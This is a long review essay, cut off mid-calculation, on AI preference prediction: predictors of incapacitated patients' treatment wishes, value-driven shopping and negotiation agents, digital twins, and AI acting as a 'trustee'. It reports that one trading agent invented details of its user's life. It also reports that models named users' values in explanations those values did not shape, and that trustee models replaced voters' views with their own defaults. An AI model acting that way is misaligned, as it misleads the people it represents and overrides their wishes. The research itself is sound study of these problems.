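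Every response from the four models mentioned the patient's values, even when those values barely changed the recommendation. A surrogate therefore can't treat a phrase such as "given your mother's wish to stay independent" as evidence that her wish affected the advice. A better check is to state the opposite value and see whether the recommendation changes. Instructions to the model helped only slightly. When GPT-5.2 had to score each treatment against several criteria before choosing, its rating moved in the expected direction for five of eight statements instead of four. Asking it to list the patient's values before choosing made it slightly less sensitive to them.

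Giving a model examples of a person's choices doesn't reliably solve the problem, although it helped GPT-4 in Cheng and colleagues' tests. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney produced little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted that person's other decisions with 82% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well. A P4 might therefore work better if a language model conducted the conversation and a simpler statistical model made the prediction.

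### Technical objections and replies

The P4 proposal drew 15 responses in *The American Journal of Bioethics* alone, and Earp and colleagues answered these and other critics in 2026. Some critics doubt that prediction can respect a patient's autonomy (discussed in a later section), and others doubt that a P4 would work.

One technical problem is prompt sensitivity. Sharadin points out that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness or choice of words, can substantially change a language model's answer, so it is hard to know which wording produces the model's real prediction about the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that framing affects people too, and that developers can combine answers to several versions of a question or restrict users to tested prompts.

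Combining a model's answers to different wordings of the same question should work if the wording has random effects. If the model predicts "accept" for five wordings and "refuse" for five others, a doctor at least learns that the prediction is unreliable. Combining the answers won't help if every wording biases the model in the same direction.

Validation is a harder problem, because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction is right. Earp and colleagues reply that a relative's guess can't be checked this way either, which is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on a relative instead of a P4.

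A comparison on hypothetical scenarios may favour the computer, though. A model trained on questionnaire answers learns how people answer questionnaires, including the answers they base on mistaken beliefs about CPR. If a man answers that he would want CPR, but his wife knows he would refuse it once a doctor had explained it, she would lose a point for saying so. The model could beat her on the questionnaire and still be a worse guide in hospital. Researchers could reduce this problem by explaining the treatment and its odds to patients before recording the answers used for scoring.

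Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, raised the concern that a fine-tuned model might default to the views most common in its original training data even when a patient holds the opposite view. The reply is that developers can control how strongly the patient's own data influences the model, and that only experiments can show whether this is enough. Because a model can have high overall accuracy while being wrong about nearly everyone with unusual wishes, researchers should report accuracy separately for people who gave the less common answer. These people have the most to gain from a personalised model.

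Critics also doubt that a language model can understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues think it may not need to. If a man would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery, his family can act on that without knowing why. They add that a P4 could cite evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. A quotation like that is useful because the family can check it against the email. A general explanation from the model is much weaker evidence, because the models in Basu's study often acknowledged values that hardly changed their advice.

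The quality of the personal data also matters. People often present a polished version of themselves on social media, and a post about running a marathon is little help in predicting whether someone would want a ventilator. Earp and colleagues respond that people may also give doctors the answers they think are socially acceptable, and that a P4 could use interviews and questionnaires instead of social media posts. Thiha and colleagues' results support collecting answers about medical dilemmas, but there is no comparable evidence that emails or posts improve predictions about treatment.

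Rzepinski and colleagues argue for the strictest standard, that a decision based on a P4 should be certain to match the patient's preferences, not just statistically likely to. No relative could meet that standard, and many patients couldn't either, because their answers change when they are asked the same question twice. It would be more realistic to require an estimate of how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Language models can sound equally confident about strong and weak predictions, as the 2024 proposal acknowledges, so developers would have to calculate the uncertainty separately and display it.

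### Why hospitals don't use them

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) that no hospital had adopted such a predictor 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the design rather than the technical or ethical objections. In their view, developers have treated predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives, which produce a few general preferences regardless of setting, time available or people involved. They propose designing predictors for particular settings instead, such as intensive care after a severe brain injury, where families and doctors must decide quickly.

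A simpler explanation for much of the delay is that hospitals had little to adopt for most of those 18 years, since Starke and colleagues published the first machine-learning PPP only in 2025. But Ferrario and colleagues are right that a prediction has to be about the decision the family faces. The Swiss models predict whether someone would want CPR if their heart stopped, without specifying how ill they were beforehand. The son of the woman with pneumonia needs to know whether she would accept several days on a ventilator with a good chance of recovery, and even a correct prediction about CPR wouldn't tell him that.

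## How faithfully do AI agents act on a person's values outside medicine?

An agent that can't tell whether to book the five o'clock flight can ask the traveller, but the son of the woman with pneumonia can't ask his mother and may never learn whether he chose as she would have. Everyday delegates have other advantages. The traveller will fly again, so the agent can learn from what he accepts and rejects. If it books the wrong hotel, he will find out and can often cancel.

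### How everyday delegation differs from the bedside

These advantages are real but smaller than they sound. Answering questions takes up time the traveller wanted to save. Repetition gives an agent more to learn from, but also more chances to go wrong. An agent that makes 200 small decisions a year and is right 80% of the time will get 40 wrong. That may be tolerable if each mistake costs two euros, but not if one of them is a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. Feedback is also incomplete, because the traveller rarely sees the better flight the agent passed over, so he may be satisfied with poor work.

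An agent also has to deal with parties that benefit from swaying its decisions, a problem relatives mostly don't face. Shops design their pages to influence buyers, and the other side in a negotiation gains when the agent gives way.

Some of the medical findings should apply outside medicine, because they don't depend on illness. General instructions will still leave many choices open, and people will probably contradict themselves on close calls. An agent that always books the cheapest flight will also please many travellers without knowing anything about them.

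Other findings from medicine may not carry over. A written record may help a new agent more than directives helped relatives, who already knew the patient. Relatives who choose too much treatment may do so because they are afraid of letting someone die. Booking a flight involves no comparable fear, although agents do have leanings of their own.

### Past choices or written instructions?

People can teach an agent by describing what they want or by letting it see what they choose. Ellis and Huang, in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in an online experiment first reported in March 2026. About 270 people chose between pairs of gambles, such as a guaranteed prize or a good chance of a larger one. They also wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them.

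One agent received a person's first 13 choices, and another received the person's instructions. Both used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the person's choices in a second set of questions. The agent given choices was right 74% of the time and the agent given instructions 71%, compared with 65% for an agent with no information about the person.

| Type of question | Agent taught by choices | Agent taught by instructions |
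|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% |
| Designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 69% | 66% |

The two agents made different predictions for 25% of the questions. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. A lead of 3 points therefore means the agent taught by choices was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, and the other in about 11.

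Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions if they came from the harder types of question. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment, people were least consistent about the hardest cases, which makes hard choices less reliable evidence of what a person wants. They are still useful, because easy choices barely distinguish that person from anyone else.

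The instructions did worse mainly because people left things out, writing only 239 characters on average. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, they averaged 1,546 characters, and an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time, about as often as one that saw the choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore convey what the choices reveal, though most people don't manage to write ones that do.

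One pattern in the gambles shows why this is difficult. Suppose a man prefers a certain 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 40 dollars. If both chances are divided by four, he must choose between a 25% chance of 30 dollars and a 20% chance of 40 dollars. Under standard theory, he should still prefer the 30 dollars, because the second pair is just a one-in-four chance of playing the first. Many people switch to the larger prize, an inconsistency called the common ratio effect. If the man writes "I like to play it safe", an agent relying on that statement will predict his first choice correctly but may well get the second wrong. His past choices include the switch, even if he has never noticed it.

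The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no such patterns. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent taught by instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent taught by choices.

Participants also had to decide which of the two agents should choose for them, and 59% picked the one taught by their choices. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not significantly better than chance. The agent taught by choices was more accurate for 46% of all participants and less accurate for 28%. Always picking it would therefore have been right for 62% of the people for whom the agents differed in accuracy (46 of every 74), compared with 56% when participants picked for themselves.

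Most people (82%) delegated to an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake was in their expectations. Those who chose the agent that followed their instructions believed it was more accurate, when on average it was less so. Those who chose the other agent were right about which was better but greatly overestimated its lead. A person's confidence in an agent is thus weak evidence that it understands them. (People may also trust an agent too much because they helped to design it, which a later section discusses.)

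The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, but the two models treated conflicting information differently. When agents received both the instructions and the past choices, and these pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A traveller who tells his agent that price comes first, but regularly pays more to leave after breakfast, might therefore get a different flight depending on which model he uses. Neither model is clearly wrong, because he may be describing how frugal he would like to be, or he may have described himself badly.

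The experiment somewhat favours past choices, because the new questions were so similar to the old ones. Gambles also have only prizes and chances, while a flight has a price, a departure time, an airline and a seat. The language model still made good use of the choices. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 answers, was right 75% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74%.

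### Which part of a choice does an agent learn from?

Unlike gambles, most real options have many incidental features, and an agent may learn to choose by one of these instead of by what the person cares about. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models from 2024 and 2025 usually made this mistake, following the user's underlying value in only 30% of test cases.

In one of the benchmark's items, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. The first adapts to its users and tries to minimise harm to the people involved, but may not correct its past mistakes. The second uses fixed methods and reliably finds and corrects its past mistakes. The user picks the first. In all the other examples, this user also chooses tools that adapt and avoid harm over tools that use fixed methods and correct their mistakes.

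The test case swaps the features. Now the tool that avoids harm uses fixed methods, and the tool that corrects errors adapts to its users. A model that has learned "this user wants to avoid harm" will predict the first, and one that has learned "this user likes adaptable tools" will predict the second. The score is

score = (test cases where the model predicts the option with the user's value) / (all test cases)

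The models averaged 0.30, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because they usually learned the surface feature. Individual models ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. The result also varied by value, with models following tradition in 51% of cases and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) in 42%. In an exploratory analysis, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow values that the models themselves rated as unpopular and distinctive.

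The models could match options to values when the researchers told them which values were involved, but they had trouble working out the value from the examples. If a traveller always books one airline's late-morning flights, an agent can avoid the problem by asking whether he would take a different airline at the same hour.

### What agents do on a web page

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, based on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. They built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight-booking site and a restaurant guide, and gave the agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or booking a hotel.

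Each agent received a task, in some runs alone and in others with one of six general values, such as frugality or tradition, or one of six concrete preferences, such as vegan food or saving money. The researchers analysed 427 runs in which the agent reached the end.

Agents tended to choose organic products when instructed to follow universalism and family-owned businesses when instructed to follow tradition. Runs with the same value resembled each other more than runs with different values. Agents given a concrete preference took a few literal steps, such as ticking a filter for discounts, while those given a general value compared more options and explained how an option fitted the value.

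Sometimes the user's value appeared in an agent's explanation but didn't affect its choice. One agent told to respect tradition planned to look for a family-owned or long-established café, but then filtered for places with more than four stars and took the first result. Another argued that organic milk was innovative. When agents were asked to respect a preference for self-service, they mostly decided that doing the task online was enough. Basu found the same gap in models' medical advice.

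Six of the 14 tasks had badges marking discounts, bestsellers or popular choices. When the stated value was frugality, agents buying headphones consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. Agents also took fewer steps in tasks with badges. When acting on a value, GPT-4o, for example, averaged 2.6 steps in these tasks and 5.9 in the others.

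The researchers attribute this drop to the badges. They controlled for the type of task, but only some tasks had badges, and buying from the shop took fewer steps than renting a car anyway. A cleaner test would run the same task with and without badges. The headphones example is better evidence because the agents passed over a cheaper product on the same page.

Runs in which the agent's actions fitted the value took about 1.8 more steps than runs in which they didn't. That makes sense if agents go wrong by stopping too early, but the link is weak. The paper reports that it accounts for 13% of the variation, while the paper's test statistic implies about 3%. The three researchers who judged the runs each read a different part of the logs, so we don't know how much they would have agreed.

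Agents given no stated value tended to choose products with low prices and high ratings. The headphones they bought were cheaper than about 90% of those on offer, and the milk was cheaper than about 70%. There were only about four such runs for each task, so the exact figures could easily change. But the result matters because an agent given a short instruction has to fill the gaps in it. If these agents choose flights as they chose headphones, they might book a cheap 5 a.m. departure for a traveller who doesn't mention sleep. Relatives deciding for a patient fill gaps with their own preferences, which the patient often shares, whereas an agent's defaults come from its training and the web page, and the user may not know what they are.

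### Agents that bargain for people

In a negotiation, the outcome also depends on how well the user can write instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra studied this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), using a simulated market for a used car. Participants wrote one strategy for an AI buyer and another for an AI seller, and the agents then bargained with other participants' agents. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

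The seller could get 18,000 dollars elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for 22,000, so a deal at any price in between gave them a combined gain of 4,000 dollars. At 19,500, for instance, the seller would gain 1,500 and the buyer 2,500. Without a deal, neither would gain anything. Participants earned a bonus based on how much their agents gained, so they all had the same goal whatever they thought about money or cars.

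When AI agents bargained on people's behalf, outcomes depended on who wrote the instructions, more than they should have if the agents had simply pursued the goal they were given. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly, and using better models made little difference.

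Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency". Everyone in their experimental market had the same goal, so a weak result can't mean that the person valued money less. Outside the laboratory, we usually can't tell whether a weak result reflects the person's values or poor instructions. Someone whose agent accepts a low price may have wanted a quick, friendly sale, or may have instructed the agent badly.

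In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

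The company also ran three more versions of the market for research. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's agent and $2.45 less when it was the buyer's, and the median price was $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

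Hardly anyone seems to have noticed. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people saw what their agent had bought and sold, which is feedback that a patient's surrogate lacks. But without comparing the same item across markets, they couldn't tell that a better agent would have got 65 dollars for the bike.

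Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what people paid. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about 6 dollars more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Giving an agent a number seems to affect the result more than telling it what attitude to take. These results look inconsistent with Imas and colleagues' finding that instructions mattered a great deal and models very little. This may be partly because their participants wrote and tested a detailed strategy, while Anthropic's gave a short interview in which "aggressive" mostly described a manner.

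A negotiator doesn't always need to be tough. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, the agents met in over 180,000 negotiations. Agents that expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals, while longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

Two incidents in Anthropic's market show how an agent can fail its user without misjudging their tastes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had predicted his taste very well, but it either didn't know about the first snowboard or didn't take it into account. Another agent was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its user's dog. The colleague's agent mentioned moving into a new home and a "conversation-starting chair" in its reply. Anthropic suspects that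 the colleague's agent made these details up because it was imitating a person chatting online. The deal went well for both people and the dog, but a user might reasonably object to an agent that invents stories about their life, and a study that only counts matching choices would not detect this problem.

### Do digital twins work on new tasks?

A digital twin is an AI simulation of one particular person, which researchers build from that person's interviews or survey answers. The best-known early examples are the interview-based simulations that Park and colleagues made in 2024. Later work such as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites their original headline figure of 85%. This is easy to misread as the share of answers that the simulations got right. It is in fact a ratio:

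normalised accuracy = (share of answers the simulation gets right) / (share of answers the person repeats two weeks later)

If people repeat about 80% of their answers, an adjusted score of 85% means about 68% of the predictions were correct. The adjustment raises the score of any predictor, even one that knows nothing about the individual. By the revised paper's figures, always guessing the most common answer would score 0.593 / 0.795, or about 75%. The gap between 75% and 85% better indicates how much the interviews contributed, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from two versions of the study.

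The interviews and survey questions in that work also covered similar topics, such as people's politics and family lives. But an agent has to predict choices in situations its user never discussed. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins on tasks unlike the data used to build them. Twins built from detailed data about a person had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only the person's demographic details and 0.629 for random answers.

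This measure gives credit for near misses, which is why random answers do so well. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a twin that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75. So the twins' 0.748 is not strong evidence that they captured anything specific to each person.

Correlation is a better test, because it measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. The average correlation was 0.197. If the answers are normally distributed, someone who used the twins to guess which of two people would give the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time. Twins that had only demographic details had a lower correlation, so the individual data helped a little. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, which is a particular problem for anyone with unusual wishes.

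*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality tests. Models predicted people's scores from text those people had written, and many achieved a low average error by staying close to scores typical of the population. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of predicting individuals, but only for some traits. Accurate predictions about groups can also be mistaken for knowledge of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports a model that correctly predicts the direction of group differences 84.3% of the time. That is useful to a pollster, but an agent that knows older people usually prefer later flights can still be wrong about a particular older traveller.

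These problems can persist with newer models. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), digital twins based on Google's Gemini and on GPT-5-mini answered open questions about advertising claims and mailers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (quick and intuitive) to 4 (slow and deliberate). In both tasks and with both models, the twins' answers were significantly more deliberate than those of the people they represented. A twin that reasons more carefully than its user may sometimes make a better choice, but not necessarily the one the user would have made.

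## Should a delegate always choose what the person would have chosen?

Accuracy studies score a delegate on whether it makes the same choice as the person it represents. The American Bar Foundation (2014) likens these studies to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. It objects that they assume that patients have knowable preferences, that surrogates have accurate information and that nothing changes over time. The studies also tend to assume that patients want a surrogate to reproduce their answers, an assumption researchers have checked by asking patients.

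### How much leeway do people give?

In *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

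Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005), in *Micromanaging Death*, questioned 337 outpatients aged 65 or over and their chosen surrogates. Only 9% thought surrogates should have no leeway. Of the patients who wanted a directive, half preferred one with only general statements about values or goals. This preference makes more sense if they trusted the surrogate to decide than if they wanted their own decisions reproduced, because general values are a weak guide to which treatments a patient would choose.

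On average, patients wanted surrogates to have more leeway than the surrogates thought they should have. The son of the woman with pneumonia might therefore follow her remark about machines more strictly than she would have wanted.

By contrast, in a German survey of 402 people who had written directives, 69.1% wanted their directive to bind even their surrogate strictly, and 23.9% would let the surrogate depart from it. People with life-threatening illnesses cared more about strictness. The sample may overrepresent people who want strictness, because the researchers found participants through palliative care institutions and planning advice centres, and someone who is happy to leave decisions to a relative has less reason to write a directive. The three studies also asked different questions, so the differences between their results (9%, 39% and 69%) may not reflect differences between countries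 or decades. Still, this variation means a delegate can't assume how much leeway a particular person would give, and has to ask.

### Accuracy is one priority among several

*Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity* (Rid, Wesley and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,169 patients at a hospital and its clinics in Washington, DC. For 38.8%, the most important goal was getting the treatments they wanted or avoiding those they didn't. Another 20.0% put sparing their family stress or expense first, and 14.6% put having their family help with the decision first. A quarter named no single goal. So a delegate who only tries to match the patient's treatment choice pursues the top priority of fewer than half of these patients, although most of the others also considered that goal important.

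The same survey described a PPP, which predicts a patient's choice from data on similar people. Asked how doctors should use one if they lost capacity after a car accident, 78.9% wanted it to play some part and 15.2% wanted it to play none. Most of the supporters wanted it to advise their family:

| How doctors should use the prediction | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
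| Follow it unless the family objects | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family objects | 7.1% |
| Not at all | 15.2% |

The 78.9% probably overstates people's enthusiasm. When the researchers first described the predictor, only 55.2% thought it sounded like a good idea. Before answering the later question, respondents read others suggesting that it might reduce the family's stress and make the right treatment more likely, which may have persuaded some of them. Rid and her colleague Wendler had also proposed the PPP themselves. About one in six respondents skipped the question on how to use it, but support would be about 66% even if all of them were opposed.

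In another question, respondents chose what doctors should do if the predictor improved the chance of getting the treatment the patient would want. Only 13.3% wanted doctors to use the most accurate method even if that meant their family wouldn't help decide. Most people who put getting the right treatment first apparently still wanted their family involved.

Opponents mostly said that they were unique or that their family already knew their wishes. A few worried about stereotyping. One man wrote that being Hispanic, Catholic, gay and on a low income did not mean he would want the same things as other men who fit that description.

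Relatives often aim for something other than what the patient would have chosen. In one study, surrogates for hospital patients focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences, though they gave preferences more weight when there was a directive. Some surrogates interviewed about PPPs said they wouldn't use one even if it was more accurate, because they based decisions on what they thought was best for the patient.

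### Does a correct prediction respect the person's autonomy?

Critics argue that even if a patient wants an accurate prediction, it can fail to respect her if it rests on the wrong kind of evidence. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares PPPs with sentencing by statistics. A judge should consider only what makes this offender likely to reoffend, not how often people of the same race do. Likewise, he argues, a decision about resuscitation should rest on whatever disposes this patient to want it or not. A correlation between race and resuscitation preferences may predict her answer well, but it is not one of her reasons.

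The comparison is persuasive, but a judge can ignore the statistics and sentence an offender for the crime alone, while a doctor has no neutral option. Giving the patient a ventilator may go against her wishes, and so may withholding it. If the doctor knows nothing else about her, ignoring what similar people want only makes a mistake more likely.

Sharadin's standard would also rule out much of what relatives do. A daughter who predicts her mother's wishes from her own is relying on a correlation between family members. We could conclude that she is failing to respect her mother too, but few critics of patient preference predictors (PPPs) want to stop relying on relatives.

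A P4 is supposed to avoid the objection by using the patient's own words and choices, and Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that it does. His remaining moral worry is that a system trained to predict preferences can also improve its score by changing them. If a streaming service keeps recommending the same kind of film, for example, viewers may come to like it. This worry is weak for a model that learns from a fixed set of emails and makes one prediction about an unconscious patient, because the model cannot influence her. It is stronger for a planning tool that a person consults for years, or for an agent that decides which flights a traveller sees.

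Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, recounts Annoni's argument that personal data isn't enough either, because autonomy depends on taking part in the decision as well as on getting the right result. Earp and colleagues accept that the process matters, but reply that P4s "draw directly from the patient's own recorded expressions and behaviours" and so preserve some of her agency. Annoni answers that the patient must have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination, such as signing a directive, and that an attitude revealed in an email is not a decision.

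He is right that predicting a choice is different from carrying one out. But a patient can also choose how decisions will be made for her. When she names her daughter as surrogate, doctors follow the daughter because the patient chose her, even though chosen surrogates predict no better than other relatives. By the same reasoning, a patient who asks her doctors to consult a predictor has exercised her autonomy, and the survey suggests that many people would ask for this. This reasoning doesn't justify using a predictor for someone who never gave permission.

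Ballantyne and Style suggest another way to involve the patient, which Earp and colleagues welcome. The P4 would fill in an advance directive while she still has capacity, and she would correct and approve it. Her approval would turn the prediction into a decision, provided she really considers the answers. In Halpern and colleagues' experiment, many patients kept whichever goal was already marked on the form, so a signature on a pre-filled directive could be very weak evidence that the patient made a decision.

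### Should an AI predict, or just find the evidence?

Marchegiani has a more practical objection. A P4 is meant to give accurate answers based on evidence about the individual. She argues that if the patient's emails and messages contain relevant evidence, people should read it directly, so the P4 is unnecessary. If the messages contain none, the model relies on patterns in other people's text, so its answer is unhelpful, and misleading if the family thinks it came from the patient.

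Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly conclude that she would refuse life support, but the family would learn more from the message, including how recent and serious it was. In another version, Alice never said anything relevant, and the P4 produces an equally confident answer.

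In the most realistic version of the case, the evidence about Alice's values conflicts. For years she repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend while still telling her family what they expect to hear. Marchegiani expects a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) to reproduce the older view because it appears more often in the data.

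She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's records and display relevant statements for and against treatment, word for word, with the date, the context and a link to the original. The family and doctors would then weigh them. This would expose more private material than a P4 does, including other people's messages, so she suggests an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

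Her argument works well for a single revealing message, but evidence can be informative without being decisive. Suppose a patient has answered 28 questions about treatments that differ in survival, side effects and cost. No single answer states what she would choose in a new case, but together they may show how she trades one feature against another. Her family would struggle to work this out from the list, but a statistical model can estimate it. The P4 prototype that learned from dilemmas predicted far better than surrogates did, though in only 12 pairs. A P4 can therefore be useful even when no statement from the patient settles the matter.

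Reading the evidence directly may also help less than Marchegiani expects. Reading directives made relatives no more accurate but helped some hospital doctors who had never met the patients, so a retriever might be most useful to strangers. Someone would have to test a retriever against a P4 on the same patients.

If the aim is to match the patient's choice, a prediction based on other people is still better than nothing when there is no personal evidence. It fails only Marchegiani's requirement that the answer rest on evidence about the individual. But she is right that the family must be able to tell whether a prediction is based on the patient or on other people. She also sensibly warns against letting a P4 speak in the patient's voice, because a relative who recognises Alice's turns of phrase may mistake a guess for her wishes.

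Earp and colleagues completed their reply to critics before her paper came out. They argue there that developers can control how far a model falls back on general patterns, and that it can draw on far more material than any relative could remember or read. Neither point shows the family where a particular answer came from. (Both sides also cite the figure of about 85% from Park and colleagues' simulations, which Marchegiani misreads as the share of correct predictions.)

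A system could combine the two designs by retrieving the relevant statements, making a prediction from them and showing the family both, so they could check the prediction against Alice's words. It should also be able to report that it found nothing relevant.

### Serving the person's interests instead

Much of this dispute assumes that the aim is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would have chosen. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that even if critics are right that impersonal information has no place in substituted judgment, predictors could still make best-interests decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. The benefit could be large because such decisions are common in intensive care, and developers could settle the technical questions there, where using predictors is less contested.

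This answers Sharadin well, because the best interests standard has traditionally been based on what a reasonable person would want, and information about other people is relevant to that. But a popular choice isn't necessarily a good one, especially when it comes from a mistake, as many Swiss adults' wish for CPR did. For this use, developers need the choices of people who understand the treatment.

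The two standards are also closer than their names suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that much of what is good for a person consists in getting what she values, so a careful judgment of her interests has to consider her point of view. The standards lead to different decisions when fulfilling one of her wishes would badly damage other things she cares about. A delegate acting in her interests could then protect those things, but one following her likely choice could not.

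### When an AI acts as a trustee

Political theorists have long debated a similar question about elected representatives. They use "delegate" more narrowly, to mean a representative who votes as the constituents would, and they call a representative who votes on their own judgment of what is best a "trustee". Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

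Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters, then had four models vote for each of them on 15 contested topics and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination. As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person in the short and long term, and the researchers combined the estimates. In the simpler version, with w as the weight on the short term:

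utility = w × short-term utility + (1 − w) × long-term utility

Suppose a model estimates that a new policy would be worth 30 to a voter in the short term and 80 in the long term, compared with 60 and 50 without it. If w, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, the policy scores 40 and its absence 58, so the trustee votes no. If w is 0.2, the scores are 70 and 52, and it votes yes. Whoever sets w therefore decides the vote, even though the estimates stay the same, and in the experiment the researchers set it rather than the voter.

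When trustees put most of the weight on the long term, they agreed with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested topics, trustees moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The predicted votes of Republican and low-income voters changed the most.

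Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed votes and more bias. But every model's default already matched the experts on the five topics where they agreed, so both effects may just reflect the trustees moving towards the model's own view. The experiment can't show that they reasoned better about anyone's interests. The voters were also invented, and newer models may behave differently.

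The result still matters for how much leeway to give an AI. A mother who lets her daughter depart from her stated wishes has chosen someone who knows her. If she gives a language model the same freedom, the model's defaults may take the place of that knowledge. In Basu's tests, those defaults differed between models by more than a patient's stated values typically changed the advice.

### Choices with no answer to find

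A person may have no definite wishes for a delegate to follow. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks which choices an AI could not settle even if it drew correct conclusions from all the relevant data. Such an AI can help with easy choices, where a person could in principle rank the options, by finding options and estimating odds faster. Its help is more limited with choices he calls hard and transformative.

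In a hard choice, the best options are on a par, meaning neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Suppose a patient is torn between a year of life with frequent hospital visits and eight months mostly at home. If the options were exactly equal, adding a week to the longer one would make her prefer it. If she is still just as torn, they are on a par. In Villiger's account, she settles the matter by committing to one option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. An AI can help her think this through but can't find the new reason beforehand, because that reason doesn't exist until she commits.

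If she has always put home first, a model could still reasonably predict that she will again. But that prediction is about what she is likely to do, not which option is better for her. A surrogate who chose the other option wouldn't have given her something worse, yet accuracy studies count that as an error. If the user is available, an agent should leave such a choice to them, although a prediction near 50% doesn't show whether the options are on a par or the agent has too little information.

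In a transformative choice, a person can't know what an outcome would be like for her until she has lived through it, and the experience may change what she values. Suppose a ventilator gives a patient a 20% chance of full recovery, a 60% chance of survival with paralysis and a 20% chance of death. Count recovery as 1 and death as 0. She now rates life with paralysis at −0.5, but after a year of living with it she would rate it at 0.6. The expected value of the ventilator is then:

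By her present values: (0.2 × 1) + (0.6 × −0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = −0.1

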